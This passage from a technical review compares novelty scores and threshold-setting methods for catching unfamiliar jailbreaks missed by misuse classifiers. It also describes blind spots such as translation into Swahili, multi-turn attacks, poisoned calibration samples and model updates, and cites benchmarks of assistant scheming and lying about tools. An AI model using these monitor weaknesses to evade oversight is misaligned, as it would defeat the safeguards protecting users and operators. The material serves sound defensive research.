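The second loss used 17,176 jailbreaks to teach the guard what to treat as unfamiliar. Yang, Fu and colleagues do not describe removing the ten test methods, or close relatives of them, from this collection. The mean and covariance for the Mahalanobis distance came only from the Aegis prompts, but they were computed from features that the second loss had already shaped. The experiment therefore tests a guard trained on many jailbreaks against some that may be new to it, which is easier than a strict held-out-family test.

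Much of the Mahalanobis distance's 96.1% may come from differences in prompt length. The researchers kept only training prompts under 100 characters, to match the queries that customers send to Transurban, a toll-road company working with them. Role-play templates are usually much longer, and Base64 makes any text a third longer. A rule that flagged every prompt of 100 characters or more would flag none of the training prompts and probably most of the attacks, but the paper reports no such baseline.

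The ordinary test prompts were also all plain natural language. They included no harmless questions in Zulu, harmless Base64 strings or long pasted documents, so the false-positive rate does not cover the harmless inputs most likely to trigger a novelty alarm. The paper does not report how many of the 992 flagged attacks the guard would have blocked anyway, so the alarm's recall on attacks the guard misses is unknown.

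### MOOD: a guard with deliberately narrow training

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. Existing guards were trained on so much safety data that it is hard to find an attack that is new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guards on 85,164 labelled conversations that excluded certain known failures, then tested the guards on those failures. Their benchmark is called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

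MOOD has seven sets of failures, one of which contains 583 jailbroken conversations. The others contain misbehaviour by the assistant, such as extreme flattery, scheming, insecure code and lies about using software tools. A language model checked samples of the training data for each failure and usually found matches in under 1%, most of which were false positives. The original training data of the language models the guards are built on may still have included text about jailbreaks.

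Two of the novelty scores matter most here. One is the Mahalanobis distance from the average safe conversation, computed from the guard's activations at the last token. The other is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For n tokens t_1 to t_n:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(t_i | earlier tokens))

If the model gives each token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a separate language model on the safe conversations, so that strange conversations would have higher perplexity than ordinary ones. This score doesn't use the guard.

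Instead of running a separate alarm, they added the novelty score to the guard's own score:

combined score = guard score + λ × novelty score

They chose the largest λ that didn't reduce the guard's recall on known kinds of unsafe conversation. They then set every threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, so a novelty score couldn't improve recall just by raising more false alarms on familiar data. These are the results for a guard built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google:

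| Method | Recall on jailbreaks | Average recall over the seven failures |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 46.3% | 38.8% |
| Five guards, highest score | 48.4% | 37.1% |
| Guard and perplexity | 61.1% | 43.1% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis | 64.7% | 44.8% |
| Guard, perplexity and Mahalanobis | 70.0% | 45.7% |

The guard alone missed about 313 of the 583 jailbreaks. Adding the Mahalanobis distance caught a net 107 more, so it recovered at least 34% of the misses. Adding both the distance and perplexity recovered at least 44%. This is the best available evidence that a novelty score can catch jailbreaks that a guard misses.

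The Mahalanobis distance also raised jailbreak recall on other models, by 9 to 22 points across six guards built on Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. Adding perplexity was less dependable. On the 27-billion-parameter Gemma guard, recall was 62.4% with the Mahalanobis distance alone and 51.6% with both scores. Feng and colleagues used the same training settings for every model size and suspect that these suited the largest Gemma poorly.

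Running five guards barely helped because their outputs were highly correlated. Guards with the same training data and design tend to make the same mistakes, so disagreement among them is a weak sign that a jailbreak is new.

More varied training data can help as much as novelty scores. The smallest Gemma guard caught 27.4% of the jailbreaks on its own and 43.8% with both novelty scores. When Feng and colleagues also trained it on the six other kinds of failure, it caught 44.1% without a novelty score. They found that training on other kinds of failure didn't help reliably across failures, so they don't recommend relying on varied data alone. They didn't report whether the two gains add together.

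### Failures that no score caught

No method worked on some of the other failures. The Gemma 2 9B guard caught 0.0% of the insecure code and 0.6% of the conversations in which the assistant lied about missing tools. With the Mahalanobis distance, recall rose only to 1.8% and 2.7%, respectively. With both novelty scores, it was 0.6% and 0.7%, less than the 1% that a random alarm would catch at this threshold.

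Perplexity was poor at detecting lies about tools because it averages over the whole conversation, and a false claim that an order has gone through may take just a few words. Suppose a normal conversation has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, which gives a perplexity of 2. If five of those tokens instead have a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises only to 2.7. Extreme flattery is easier to detect because the unusual language runs through the whole reply. For the same reason, a page of Base64 is probably easier to detect than a short harmful instruction in a long, ordinary document, which changes the average very little.

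Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of their largest Qwen guard in two dimensions to see what the Mahalanobis distance was detecting. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, running from safe to unsafe. Some of the supposedly new failures, including flattery, lay along the same line, and adding the distance improved their recall relatively little. Others lay well away from the line, and their recall improved more in relative terms, though often from near zero.

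Their explanation is that a guard's representations can lose distinctions that didn't matter in training, as in Li and colleagues' experiment with dogs and cats.

The plot also illustrates a weakness of MaxLogit. A conversation far to one side of the line may get the same logits as an ordinary safe one, even though its Mahalanobis distance is large. This is an inference from a two-dimensional picture of a much larger space, and Feng and colleagues didn't test MaxLogit.

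### The Swahili test

MOOD also includes harmless conversations that look unfamiliar. Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili and counted how many each method flagged, at the threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations:

| Method | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard alone | 0.0% |
| Guard and perplexity | 10.9% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis | 98.4% |
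| Guard, perplexity and Mahalanobis | 97.8% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% |

The single addition with the best jailbreak recall would therefore have flagged nearly every Swahili speaker. Adding just 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to estimate the mean and covariance cut the rate to 7.6%, and average recall on the seven failures stayed at 44.8%.

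A few examples can make such a large difference because the distance is measured relative to the spread of the data. Suppose 10,000 English conversations have a standard deviation of 0.1 in some direction, and Swahili conversations lie 20 units away in that direction, or 200 standard deviations. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the data raises the standard deviation to about 0.9, so the next Swahili conversation is only about 22 standard deviations away.

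The same change makes every departure in that direction look less unusual, including a harmful request translated into Swahili. MOOD has no harmful Swahili conversations, so it doesn't show how many the fix would let through. The guard's perfect score on harmless Swahili is also ambiguous. The guard may have classified the conversations by their content, or it may label almost anything in Swahili safe, in which case translation would be an easy way past it.

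The Swahili result is mildly encouraging for MaxLogit. If the mean logit hardly varies, a MaxLogit alarm on a two-label guard amounts to a lower threshold on the unsafe probability. The guard gave the Swahili conversations low unsafe scores, so such an alarm would probably flag far fewer of them than the Mahalanobis distance did, but for the same reason it would also detect fewer new kinds of input.

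### Trust The Typical: modelling only safe text

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) presents T3, a system that uses no harmful examples. It learns what safe prompts look like and treats anything else as a possible threat.

T3 passes each prompt through three general-purpose embedding models and, for each model, compares the prompt with a reference collection of safe prompts in four ways. The first two measures record whether the new prompt falls within the usual neighbourhood of any safe prompt, and count how many such neighbourhoods it falls within. The other two use a neighbourhood around the new prompt, just wide enough to hold its nearest neighbours in the test batch. They record whether any safe reference prompts fall inside it, and count how many do. T3 then fits a model to the resulting twelve numbers for safe prompts, and flags prompts that fit it badly. The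 model is either a Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine, depending on the version.

Ganguly and colleagues also tested the energy score and the Mahalanobis distance. The table gives the AUROC on five collections of harmful prompts, with ordinary instructions as the safe data and the Gaussian mixture version of T3:

| Harmful prompts | Energy | Mahalanobis | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
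| AdvBench | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| HarmBench | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| BeaverTails | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.73 |

The energy score performed close to chance, but this is weak evidence against logit scores on a misuse classifier. The energy score is computed from logits, which embedding models don't produce. For methods that need logits, Ganguly and colleagues trained a small auxiliary classifier to separate safe prompts from synthetic background text. That classifier was never trained to recognise misuse, so there is little reason to expect its logits to differ between harmful and safe prompts.

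The Mahalanobis distance often scored far below 0.5, meaning the harmful prompts looked more typical than the safe ones. A short request in plain English for something dangerous isn't unusual as writing, and a varied collection of safe instructions may contain many stranger texts. Collections of undisguised requests, such as AdvBench and HarmBench, also test new harmful content more than new attack methods.

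The Mahalanobis distance did much better in MOOD, where it used the guard's own activations. Ganguly and colleagues argue that training a model for a specific task damages the structure that makes unfamiliar text stand out, so general-purpose embeddings should work better. Feng and colleagues found the opposite. Their combined score caught 64.7% of jailbreaks with last-token activations from their trained Gemma 2 9B guard, compared with 50.0% with activations from the same model before guard training. A team that already has a guard is therefore better off starting with that guard's activations.

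T3's reported error rates are harder to interpret than its AUROC. They appear to be the share of attacks that T3 misses when it flags 5% of safe prompts, although the paper defines them as the share of safe prompts that T3 flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones. One test with 250 safe prompts and 46 attacks gave a rate of 4.35%, which matches 2 of the 46 attacks but no whole number of the 250 safe prompts. If so, the Gaussian mixture version missed 16% of AdvBench, 54% of JailbreakBench, 59% of MaliciousInstruct and 67% of HarmBench.

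T3's most interesting result for jailbreaks comes from the test with 46 attacks, which used HILL, a method that rewrites harmful requests as innocent-sounding study questions, such as asking for an explanation of a chemical reaction for a course. T3 reached an AUROC of 0.98, even though such prompts should be hard for any novelty score to detect. The sample is small, and all the safe prompts came from Dolly, a single collection of instructions. The HILL prompts may have stood out because their style differed from Dolly's, in which case they would be harder to spot in more varied traffic.

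T3's tests may make it look stronger than it would be in a live service, because the neighbourhood drawn around a new prompt depends on the other prompts in the batch. If a batch contains many similar attacks, they sit close together, so each one's neighbourhood is small and contains few safe prompts. A lone attack among harmless prompts would have a wider neighbourhood with more safe prompts in it, and would look more normal. T3's error rate on four toxicity tests was below 2% with all four of its measures, but between 21% and 35% without the ones that depend on the batch.

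The other is the choice of harmless prompts. To test whether T3 wrongly flags safe prompts that sound alarming, Ganguly and colleagues used 3,500 such prompts as the reference collection and 1,500 more from the same benchmark as the test. T3 achieved an AUROC of up to 0.93, but it had already learned from the reference collection that such prompts were normal. The multilingual tests have a similar gap. Detection of harmful prompts was steady across more than 14 languages, but the results include no separate false-positive rate for harmless prompts in each language. The Mahalanobis distance failed on such prompts in MOOD.

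Ganguly and colleagues also describe a case where every method they tried failed, scoring about 0.5. They used the preferred replies from an Anthropic dataset as safe text and the rejected replies as harmful text. The two often differed by only a few words, and some of the "safe" replies contained lists of profanities.

### Representational Contrastive Scoring: telling malice from novelty

Hua, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, try to keep detectors from confusing unfamiliar inputs with harmful ones. They study models that accept images as well as text, so some of the attacks hide instructions in pictures.

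They first show how easy the usual test can be. They computed the Mahalanobis distance from activations in a middle layer of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, using only 414 harmless examples. This distance separated three collections of jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.994, better than every specialised detector they compared. However, all the harmless test prompts came from the same dataset as the 414 examples, so any sign of a different source would have been enough to separate the groups.

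JailDAM, an earlier detector trained only on harmless data, was then tested with some harmless inputs from unfamiliar sources, including questions about medical images. It still caught about 95% of the attacks, but its precision fell from 95% to 57% and its AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.71.

Their solution is to measure two distances, one to known harmless data and one to known attacks:

score = distance to the nearest harmless group − distance to the nearest attack group

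A high score means the input is closer to known attacks than to harmless data. Suppose a question about an X-ray lies 9 units from the nearest harmless group and 12 from the nearest attacks. A novelty alarm with a threshold of 5 would flag it, but the contrastive method would not, because its score is 9 − 12 = −3. A new jailbreak that lies 9 units from harmless data and 4 from known attacks scores 9 − 4 = 5, and the contrastive method flags it.

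One version of the method uses Mahalanobis distances and another uses the distance to the 50th-nearest neighbour. Both use activations from a middle layer of the protected model. A small neural network, trained to place harmless and malicious examples far apart, first compresses these activations from about 4,000 numbers to 256.

For the main test, Hua and colleagues trained on two families of attack from JailbreakV-28K and tested on a third. The test also mixed several sources of harmless and malicious inputs, in equal numbers. On LLaVA, the results were:

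| Detector | AUROC | Attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM, harmless data only | 0.789 | 70.6% | 27.1% |
| JailDAM with the two-distance idea | 0.915 | 93.4% | 24.4% |
| HiddenDetect, an earlier detector that reads activations | 0.901 | 79.9% | 16.8% |
| Contrastive score, nearest neighbours | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| Contrastive score, Mahalanobis | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |

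The comparison between the two versions of JailDAM is the most informative because they differ mainly in the addition of known attacks. Adding them raised the AUROC by almost 13 points, even though the test included an attack family that the detector hadn't trained on. The false-positive rates are still far too high for a live service. Hua and colleagues chose thresholds that balance false positives against missed attacks. They note that a service could set a stricter threshold, but they don't report how many attacks the detectors would then catch.

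The contrastive score can miss a new attack that lies closer to harmless data than to known attacks. An attack 9 units from harmless data and 12 from known attacks scores −3, the same as the X-ray question. Hua and colleagues found this problem with multi-turn jailbreaks, which neither version of the method could detect without training examples. Adding 5 to 10 examples greatly improved performance.

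This makes the method closer to an ordinary classifier than to a novelty detector. Hua and colleagues show that the contrastive score approximates a log-likelihood ratio, log p(x | malicious) − log p(x | harmless). The gap between the logits of a two-label guard estimates the same quantity, plus a constant that depends on how common attacks were in training. MaxLogit responds mainly to the size of that gap and ignores its sign, which the contrastive score relies on.

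### What each score needs

| Score | What it reads | Extra data or models |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | The guard's class probabilities | None |
| MaxLogit and energy | The guard's logits | None, unless training includes an extra loss |
| Disagreement between guards | Outputs of several guards | More trained guards |
| Mahalanobis distance | Activations | Mean and covariance of the training data |
| Perplexity | Probabilities of every token | A second language model trained on safe text |
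| T3 | Embeddings of the prompt | Three embedding models and a safe reference collection |
| Contrastive score | Activations of the protected model | Harmless examples, known attacks and a small trained network |

Every score also needs harmless prompts for setting its threshold.

MaxLogit needs the least computation after the MSP, but for a team that runs its own guard, the Mahalanobis distance needs only slightly more. The guard already computes the activations, so the distance adds one matrix calculation per prompt. Hua and colleagues found that their full Mahalanobis version, including the small network, takes about 5.5% of the time that LLaVA takes to read the input. Perplexity needs more computation because a second language model must read the whole conversation.

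Access matters more than cost when another company runs the model. Outside users rarely get activations and may not get raw logits either, in which case they can only use the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Candogan and colleagues report promising detection on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini without the full set of logits, though their detector has to be trained on known attacks.

### Estimating how MaxLogit would do

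Only *AdaptiveGuard* tests a score closely related to MaxLogit, the energy score, on a misuse classifier and new jailbreaks. Two other results are indirectly relevant to MaxLogit because they show how much information a guard's own scores add to its verdict.

Ganguly and colleagues scored Llama Guard 3 1B first by its written verdict alone, then by the probability of "safe" computed from the logits of its two verdict words. The average AUROC over six collections of toxic comments rose from 0.62 to 0.80, so the model's uncertainty carries useful information that the written verdict omits. However, the test used rude and hateful comments rather than jailbreaks, and a guard model may be uncertain about an insult more often than about a disguised request.

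The other comes from MOOD, where Feng and colleagues varied the false-positive rate. The table gives average recall over the seven kinds of failure for the Gemma 2 9B guard:

| False-positive rate | Guard alone | Guard and Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33.7% | 34.9% |
| 1% | 38.8% | 43.1% |
| 2% | 44.1% | 56.3% |

The paper's main results give 44.8% rather than 43.1% for the combination at a 1% false-positive rate, so small differences mean little. If a service blocks at the 1% threshold and sends everything between the 1% and 2% thresholds to a second check, the guard's own score would catch about 5 more failures in every 100. A MaxLogit alarm on this guard should do about the same if the mean logit hardly varies. Adding the Mahalanobis distance at the same 2% would catch about 17 more. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, however, the distance adds only about one point, so it would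 be of little use to a service that can tolerate very few false alarms.

These averages cover all seven failures, including those that no method could detect. Feng and colleagues don't give separate figures for jailbreaks at the other thresholds. They have released their code and data, so a researcher could compute those figures and add MaxLogit to the comparison.

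## Setting the alarm threshold on real traffic

The MOOD results show that an alarm's usefulness depends heavily on its false-positive rate. Developers must choose the threshold that determines this rate before they have any examples of the attacks the alarm is meant to catch, so they set it using harmless traffic alone.

### The procedure

1. Take a random sample of recent prompts from the live service. Remove those that the classifier already blocks and any that reviewers recognise as attacks.
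2. Compute MaxLogit for each remaining prompt.
3. Choose a false-positive budget α, the share of harmless prompts that the service can afford to send to a second check.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and put the threshold τ at the α quantile. With 10,000 prompts and a 1% budget, τ is the 100th-lowest score.
5. Run the alarm on harmless prompts from later traffic and count how many it flags.

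Low MaxLogit scores indicate unfamiliar prompts, so the threshold goes in the low tail. Most other detectors give suspicious prompts high scores, so code written for them will flag the most familiar prompts unless the developer reverses the sign.

The budget depends mainly on the cost of the second check. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) studies a similar two-stage system for attacks on websites. At a 5% budget, the second stage costs more in total than the first if each second-stage check costs more than 20 times as much as a first-stage check, since 0.05 × 20 = 1. *Reflex-Guard* instead picks the threshold with the highest F1 score, but F1 depends on how common attacks are in the test data. A threshold chosen that way on data with many attacks will raise too many false alarms in traffic with few attacks. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) measures detection at a false-positive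 rate of 0.1% because harmless prompts far outnumber jailbreaks in practice.

A sample of live traffic may contain unrecognised attacks. One attack in 10,000 prompts hardly affects the threshold. But suppose 50 of the 10,000 come from a new attack family and have very low maximum logits. They make up half of the 100 prompts below the threshold, so the alarm flags only about 0.5% of harmless prompts and catches fewer attacks than it could within the false-alarm budget. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds the same effect for novelty scores in general.

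Contamination can ruin an alarm if it uses up the whole budget. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested a 1% budget with a sample of 1,000 prompts, 1% of which were the harmful prompts that their detector scored highest. The resulting threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. An attacker might try to contaminate the sample in this way.

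### How precise the threshold is

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe a version of this procedure with a statistical guarantee. For a new prompt x and n calibration prompts:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration prompts with a MaxLogit no higher than x's) / (n + 1)

The alarm flags x if p(x) ≤ α. If harmless traffic stays the same, the alarm flags at most a fraction α of it on average over possible calibration samples. But a team draws only one sample, and an unlucky one can keep the false-positive rate above α until someone resets the threshold. The table shows the range, calculated from the beta distribution, that contains the true false-positive rate for 90% of samples.

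| Calibration prompts | Budget | Threshold | True false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10th-lowest score | 0.54% to 1.57% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100th-lowest score | 0.84% to 1.17% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Lowest score | 0.005% to 0.30% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 100th-lowest score | 0.084% to 0.117% |

A service that needs more certainty of staying within its false-alarm budget can use a lower threshold. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives a method for setting one that meets the budget with a chosen probability. For a 90% chance of keeping the false-alarm rate at or below 1%, a team with 1,000 prompts would set the threshold at the sixth-lowest score instead of the tenth-lowest. With 10,000 prompts, it would use roughly the 87th-lowest instead of the 100th-lowest, so a larger sample leaves less of the budget unused.

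These calculations assume that future traffic resembles the sample. In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) show how badly that assumption can fail. They chose thresholds for a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%, using a validation set with more than 15,000 harmless text and image inputs. On harmless text from the test set, their detector's actual rate was 0.5% with one model and 6% with another. Hua and colleagues' nearest-neighbour method, with a threshold chosen by the same rule, flagged 32% of that text. With so many calibration examples, chance alone can't explain gaps this large.

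For the model with the 6% rate, most false alarms came from two sources of harmless text. An acceptable overall rate can hide a group of users whose prompts nearly always set off the alarm, as with the Swahili conversations in Feng and colleagues' benchmark. A team should check the rate separately for different kinds of traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) does this for short prompts, multi-turn conversations and long inputs from random traffic, and uses the last group only for the final test.

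### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, of which 100 come from a new attack family. An alarm with a 1% false-positive rate and a 40% true-positive rate flags about 10,000 harmless prompts and 40 attacks, so only 0.4% of its flags are real. In general, if π is the share of prompts that are attacks:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The table applies this formula to several versions of the example.

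| Traffic screened | FPR | TPR | False flags | Attacks flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 40% | 9,999 | 40 | 0.4% |
| All | 0.1% | 40% | 1,000 | 40 | 3.8% |
| All | 0.1% | 10% | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% |
| A random tenth | 1% | 40% | 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% |
| The riskiest 5%, with 80 of the attacks | 1% | 40% | 499 | 32 | 6.0% |

The second row is optimistic because a stricter threshold usually catches fewer attacks. When attacks are rare, precision is roughly π × TPR/FPR, so tightening the threshold improves precision only if the true-positive rate falls by a smaller factor than the false-positive rate.

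Screening a random tenth of traffic reduces the workload but misses nine-tenths of the attacks and leaves precision unchanged. Screening the riskiest traffic improves precision because attacks are more common there. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI has used a fast topic filter this way. Their own first stage passed about 5.5% of production traffic to the second. The example assumes that only 20 of the 100 attacks bypass the alarm, but a new jailbreak that disguises its subject could do so far more often. Harmless prompts on risky topics may also have unusual logits, so the team should set the threshold using the traffic that the filter sends to the alarm.

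Computer security has long had the same problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, its false-positive rate would have to be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson believed that staff would soon learn to ignore a less precise alarm. That risk doesn't apply to an automated second check, so a novelty alarm can work with much lower precision, provided that few of its false flags reach a person.

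Test sets with many attacks hide this problem. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. One detector they tested had an AUROC of 0.879, but its precision was only 7.6% when 2% of sessions were attacks. For the same detector, the formula implies a precision of about 0.04% when one session in 10,000 is an attack. With attacks still at 2% of sessions, precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on what share of the harmless sessions resembled attacks.

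Detection can remain high under a tighter budget. Kisielewicz and colleagues withheld whole families of web attack from everything they fitted or tuned. Jev, a commercial model used without further training, escalated at least 97.6% of each withheld family at a 5% budget and between 82% and 97% at 0.1%. However, Jev's undisclosed training data may have included these attacks.

ModernBERT, which the researchers trained themselves, is closer to a typical misuse classifier, and it did worse. Across ten training runs at the 5% budget, it escalated only 50% to 81% of path-traversal attacks withheld from training, which try to reach files outside a permitted folder. It escalated nearly all of the same requests when its training data included this type of attack. It also confidently missed 37% to 60% of the withheld attacks, giving them less than a 5% probability of being malicious. A tighter budget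 would have made these attacks harder to catch.

### Thresholds set on curated prompts

The most detailed evidence on thresholds for jailbreak detection comes from Tehabsim and colleagues. They tested four detectors that read a language model's internal workings, along with a simpler baseline, on four open models and twelve jailbreak families. None of the detectors uses MaxLogit:

- **MTK** compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmful, and flags prompts whose pattern of nearest neighbours across the model's layers is unusual for harmless text.
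- **GradSafe** compares the weight changes that a prompt would cause in training with those for known safe and unsafe prompts.
- **HiddenDetect** reads activations associated with refusal.
- **The linear probe** is a logistic regression trained on the activations of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts.
- **Windowed perplexity**, the baseline, applies perplexity to stretches of the prompt.

The linear probe is the closest to a MaxLogit alarm because it applies a threshold to a closed-set classifier's output.

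The researchers first set each threshold to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured the false-positive rate on harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which contains messages from real chatbot users:

| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
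| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Only one of the 20 combinations stayed within the 5% budget. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 also exceeded it. The small size of the Dolly sample (200 prompts) wasn't the main cause of the excess, because MTK flagged fewer harmless users when the researchers set its threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat instead. Thresholds also transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either.

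MTK and the linear probe were also at a disadvantage because their harmless reference data included Dolly prompts. Calibration prompts from the same source therefore scored as unusually ordinary. A MaxLogit alarm could easily have the same problem. If the calibration prompts resemble the classifier's training data, their top logits will be higher than those of real traffic, the threshold will be too high, and the alarm will flag too many harmless users.

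Setting the thresholds on ToxicChat instead of Dolly brought the false-positive rates close to 5% but reduced detection. The linear probe's average detection rate over the twelve families fell from 95.4% to 70.5% on Llama 2 and from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna, because much of its apparent success with the Dolly threshold had come from flagging too many prompts of every kind.

### High AUROC, almost no detection

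With the threshold set on real user traffic, MTK caught only 0.2% of SAA suffix attacks on Llama 3, although its AUROC for that family was 0.918. On Mistral, it caught 10.8% of AutoDAN attacks despite an AUROC of 0.925.

A small MaxLogit example shows how this can happen:

| Prompts | Number | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless | 92 | 5 to 9 |
| Unusual harmless | 8 | 0 to 2 |
| New attack family | 100 | 3 to 4 |

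Every attack scores lower than 92 of the 100 harmless prompts but higher than the other eight, which are unusual, so the AUROC is 0.92. Under a 5% limit on false positives, the alarm can flag only five harmless prompts. The threshold must therefore be 2 or less, at which the alarm catches no attacks. Raising the threshold to 4.5 would catch every attack, at a false-positive rate of 8%.

Tehabsim and colleagues found a jump like this on Llama 2, where MTK's detection of SAA rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. Attacks from one template tend to score alike, so a small change in the threshold can catch or miss almost the whole family. A team can't set its threshold just beyond such a jump for a family it hasn't seen.

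### Detection at a 1% budget

The researchers also tested a 1% false-positive budget, which is closer to what a live service could tolerate. The table gives the average detection rate over the twelve families, with thresholds set on real users' traffic. The actual false-positive rates were between 0.4% and 2.0%.

| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 12.5% | 17.4% | 16.0% | 36.9% |
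| GradSafe | 22.0% | 20.0% | 17.8% | 21.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.9% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 26.8% |
| Linear probe | 36.3% | 41.6% | 28.6% | 18.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 17.1% | 16.0% | 12.3% | 8.5% |

No average exceeded 41.6%. The researchers adapted some detectors to new models, so the table isn't a fair ranking of methods, but it does show how poorly AUROC predicts performance at low false-positive rates. On Llama 2, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.574, close to chance, while MTK's was 0.935. Yet perplexity caught more attacks when false positives were limited to 1%, largely because it easily detects SAA's strange suffixes. It caught every SAA attack on three of the four models, whereas the linear probe caught none on any of them.

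A stricter threshold didn't always improve precision. Lowering MTK's false-positive budget on Llama 2 from 5% to 1% cut the actual false-positive rate to about a quarter, but it also cut detection from 57.0% to 12.5%. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, this change would have lowered MTK's precision from about 0.11% to 0.09%, while the linear probe's would have risen from about 0.18% to 0.30%.

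The probe's results also give a rough estimate of how many missed attacks a MaxLogit alarm would catch if it acted as a second, lower threshold on the unsafe probability. Suppose a service blocks prompts at the probe's 1% threshold and sends those between the 1% and 5% thresholds to a second check. On average, the second check would receive 26% to 54% of the attacks that the first threshold missed, depending on the model. A random alarm that flagged the same share of harmless traffic would catch about 2% to 4% of them.

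This is encouraging because the probe hadn't trained on these attack families, but many flags would still be false. On Llama 2, a service with a million prompts and 100 attacks a day would send about 28,000 more harmless prompts to the second check and catch about 34 more attacks. The probe also missed SAA almost entirely on three of the four models, even at the 5% budget, which the average doesn't show.

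### Changing the reference examples

A detector's examples of known attacks also affect what it catches. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful reference prompts with prompts in the style of SAA, using different prompts from those in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful requests. They then reset the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate each time. The table gives the share of SAA attacks caught, followed by the average for the other eleven families:

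| Reference prompts | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0% / 61.0% | 0.2% / 78.5% | 43.8% / 47.2% | 1.1% / 56.3% |
| Ordinary replacements | 0.0% / 55.5% | 0.2% / 78.9% | 35.7% / 41.7% | 0.9% / 55.9% |
| SAA-style replacements | 70.6% / 56.4% | 100% / 72.7% | 32.4% / 9.5% | 100% / 49.2% |

The new examples raised SAA detection to 100% on Llama 3 and Vicuna but lowered detection of the other families somewhat. On Mistral, they made SAA detection worse and cut the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. Two variants of the SAA-style prompts had a similar effect on Mistral, with averages of 12.0% and 13.8%. The control caused a much smaller drop, so the style of the new examples caused most of the decline.

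With the test prompts held fixed, MTK's detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which reference prompts the researchers randomly drew, so a result from a single draw is weak evidence.

A MaxLogit alarm has no reference set, but the classifier's training data play a similar role because they determine the logits. After adding a new attack family to the training data, a team should reset the threshold and retest every family, including those the alarm used to catch. Testing only the new family would have made the change to MTK look like a complete success on Llama 3 and Vicuna.

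### Thresholds after a model update

A threshold can also become wrong when the traffic stays the same but the model changes. Shire and Kim trained linear probes on language models' activations, set thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate, and then updated the models without changing the probes or thresholds. In the first set of tests, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine cases. In a second set, with different kinds of updates and a different input format, it doubled in two of nine cases and halved in one.

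In the worst case, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the cases where the rate doubled or halved, the AUROC changed by at most 0.0058. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the ranking of prompts and the AUROC stay the same, but many harmless prompts may cross the old threshold.

MaxLogit is especially prone to this problem because training barely constrains the overall level of the logits. A retrained classifier could give every prompt the same probabilities as before but with logits 2 points lower, and a MaxLogit alarm with the old threshold might flag a large share of ordinary traffic.

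Correcting the threshold took little work and no new labels. In the first set of tests, Shire and Kim rescored stored harmless prompts with the updated model and reset the threshold, which brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. A team that uses a separate misuse classifier should do the same whenever it retrains that classifier. Rescoring stored prompts corrects only for changes in the model, so the team also needs a new sample of traffic if people start using the service differently.

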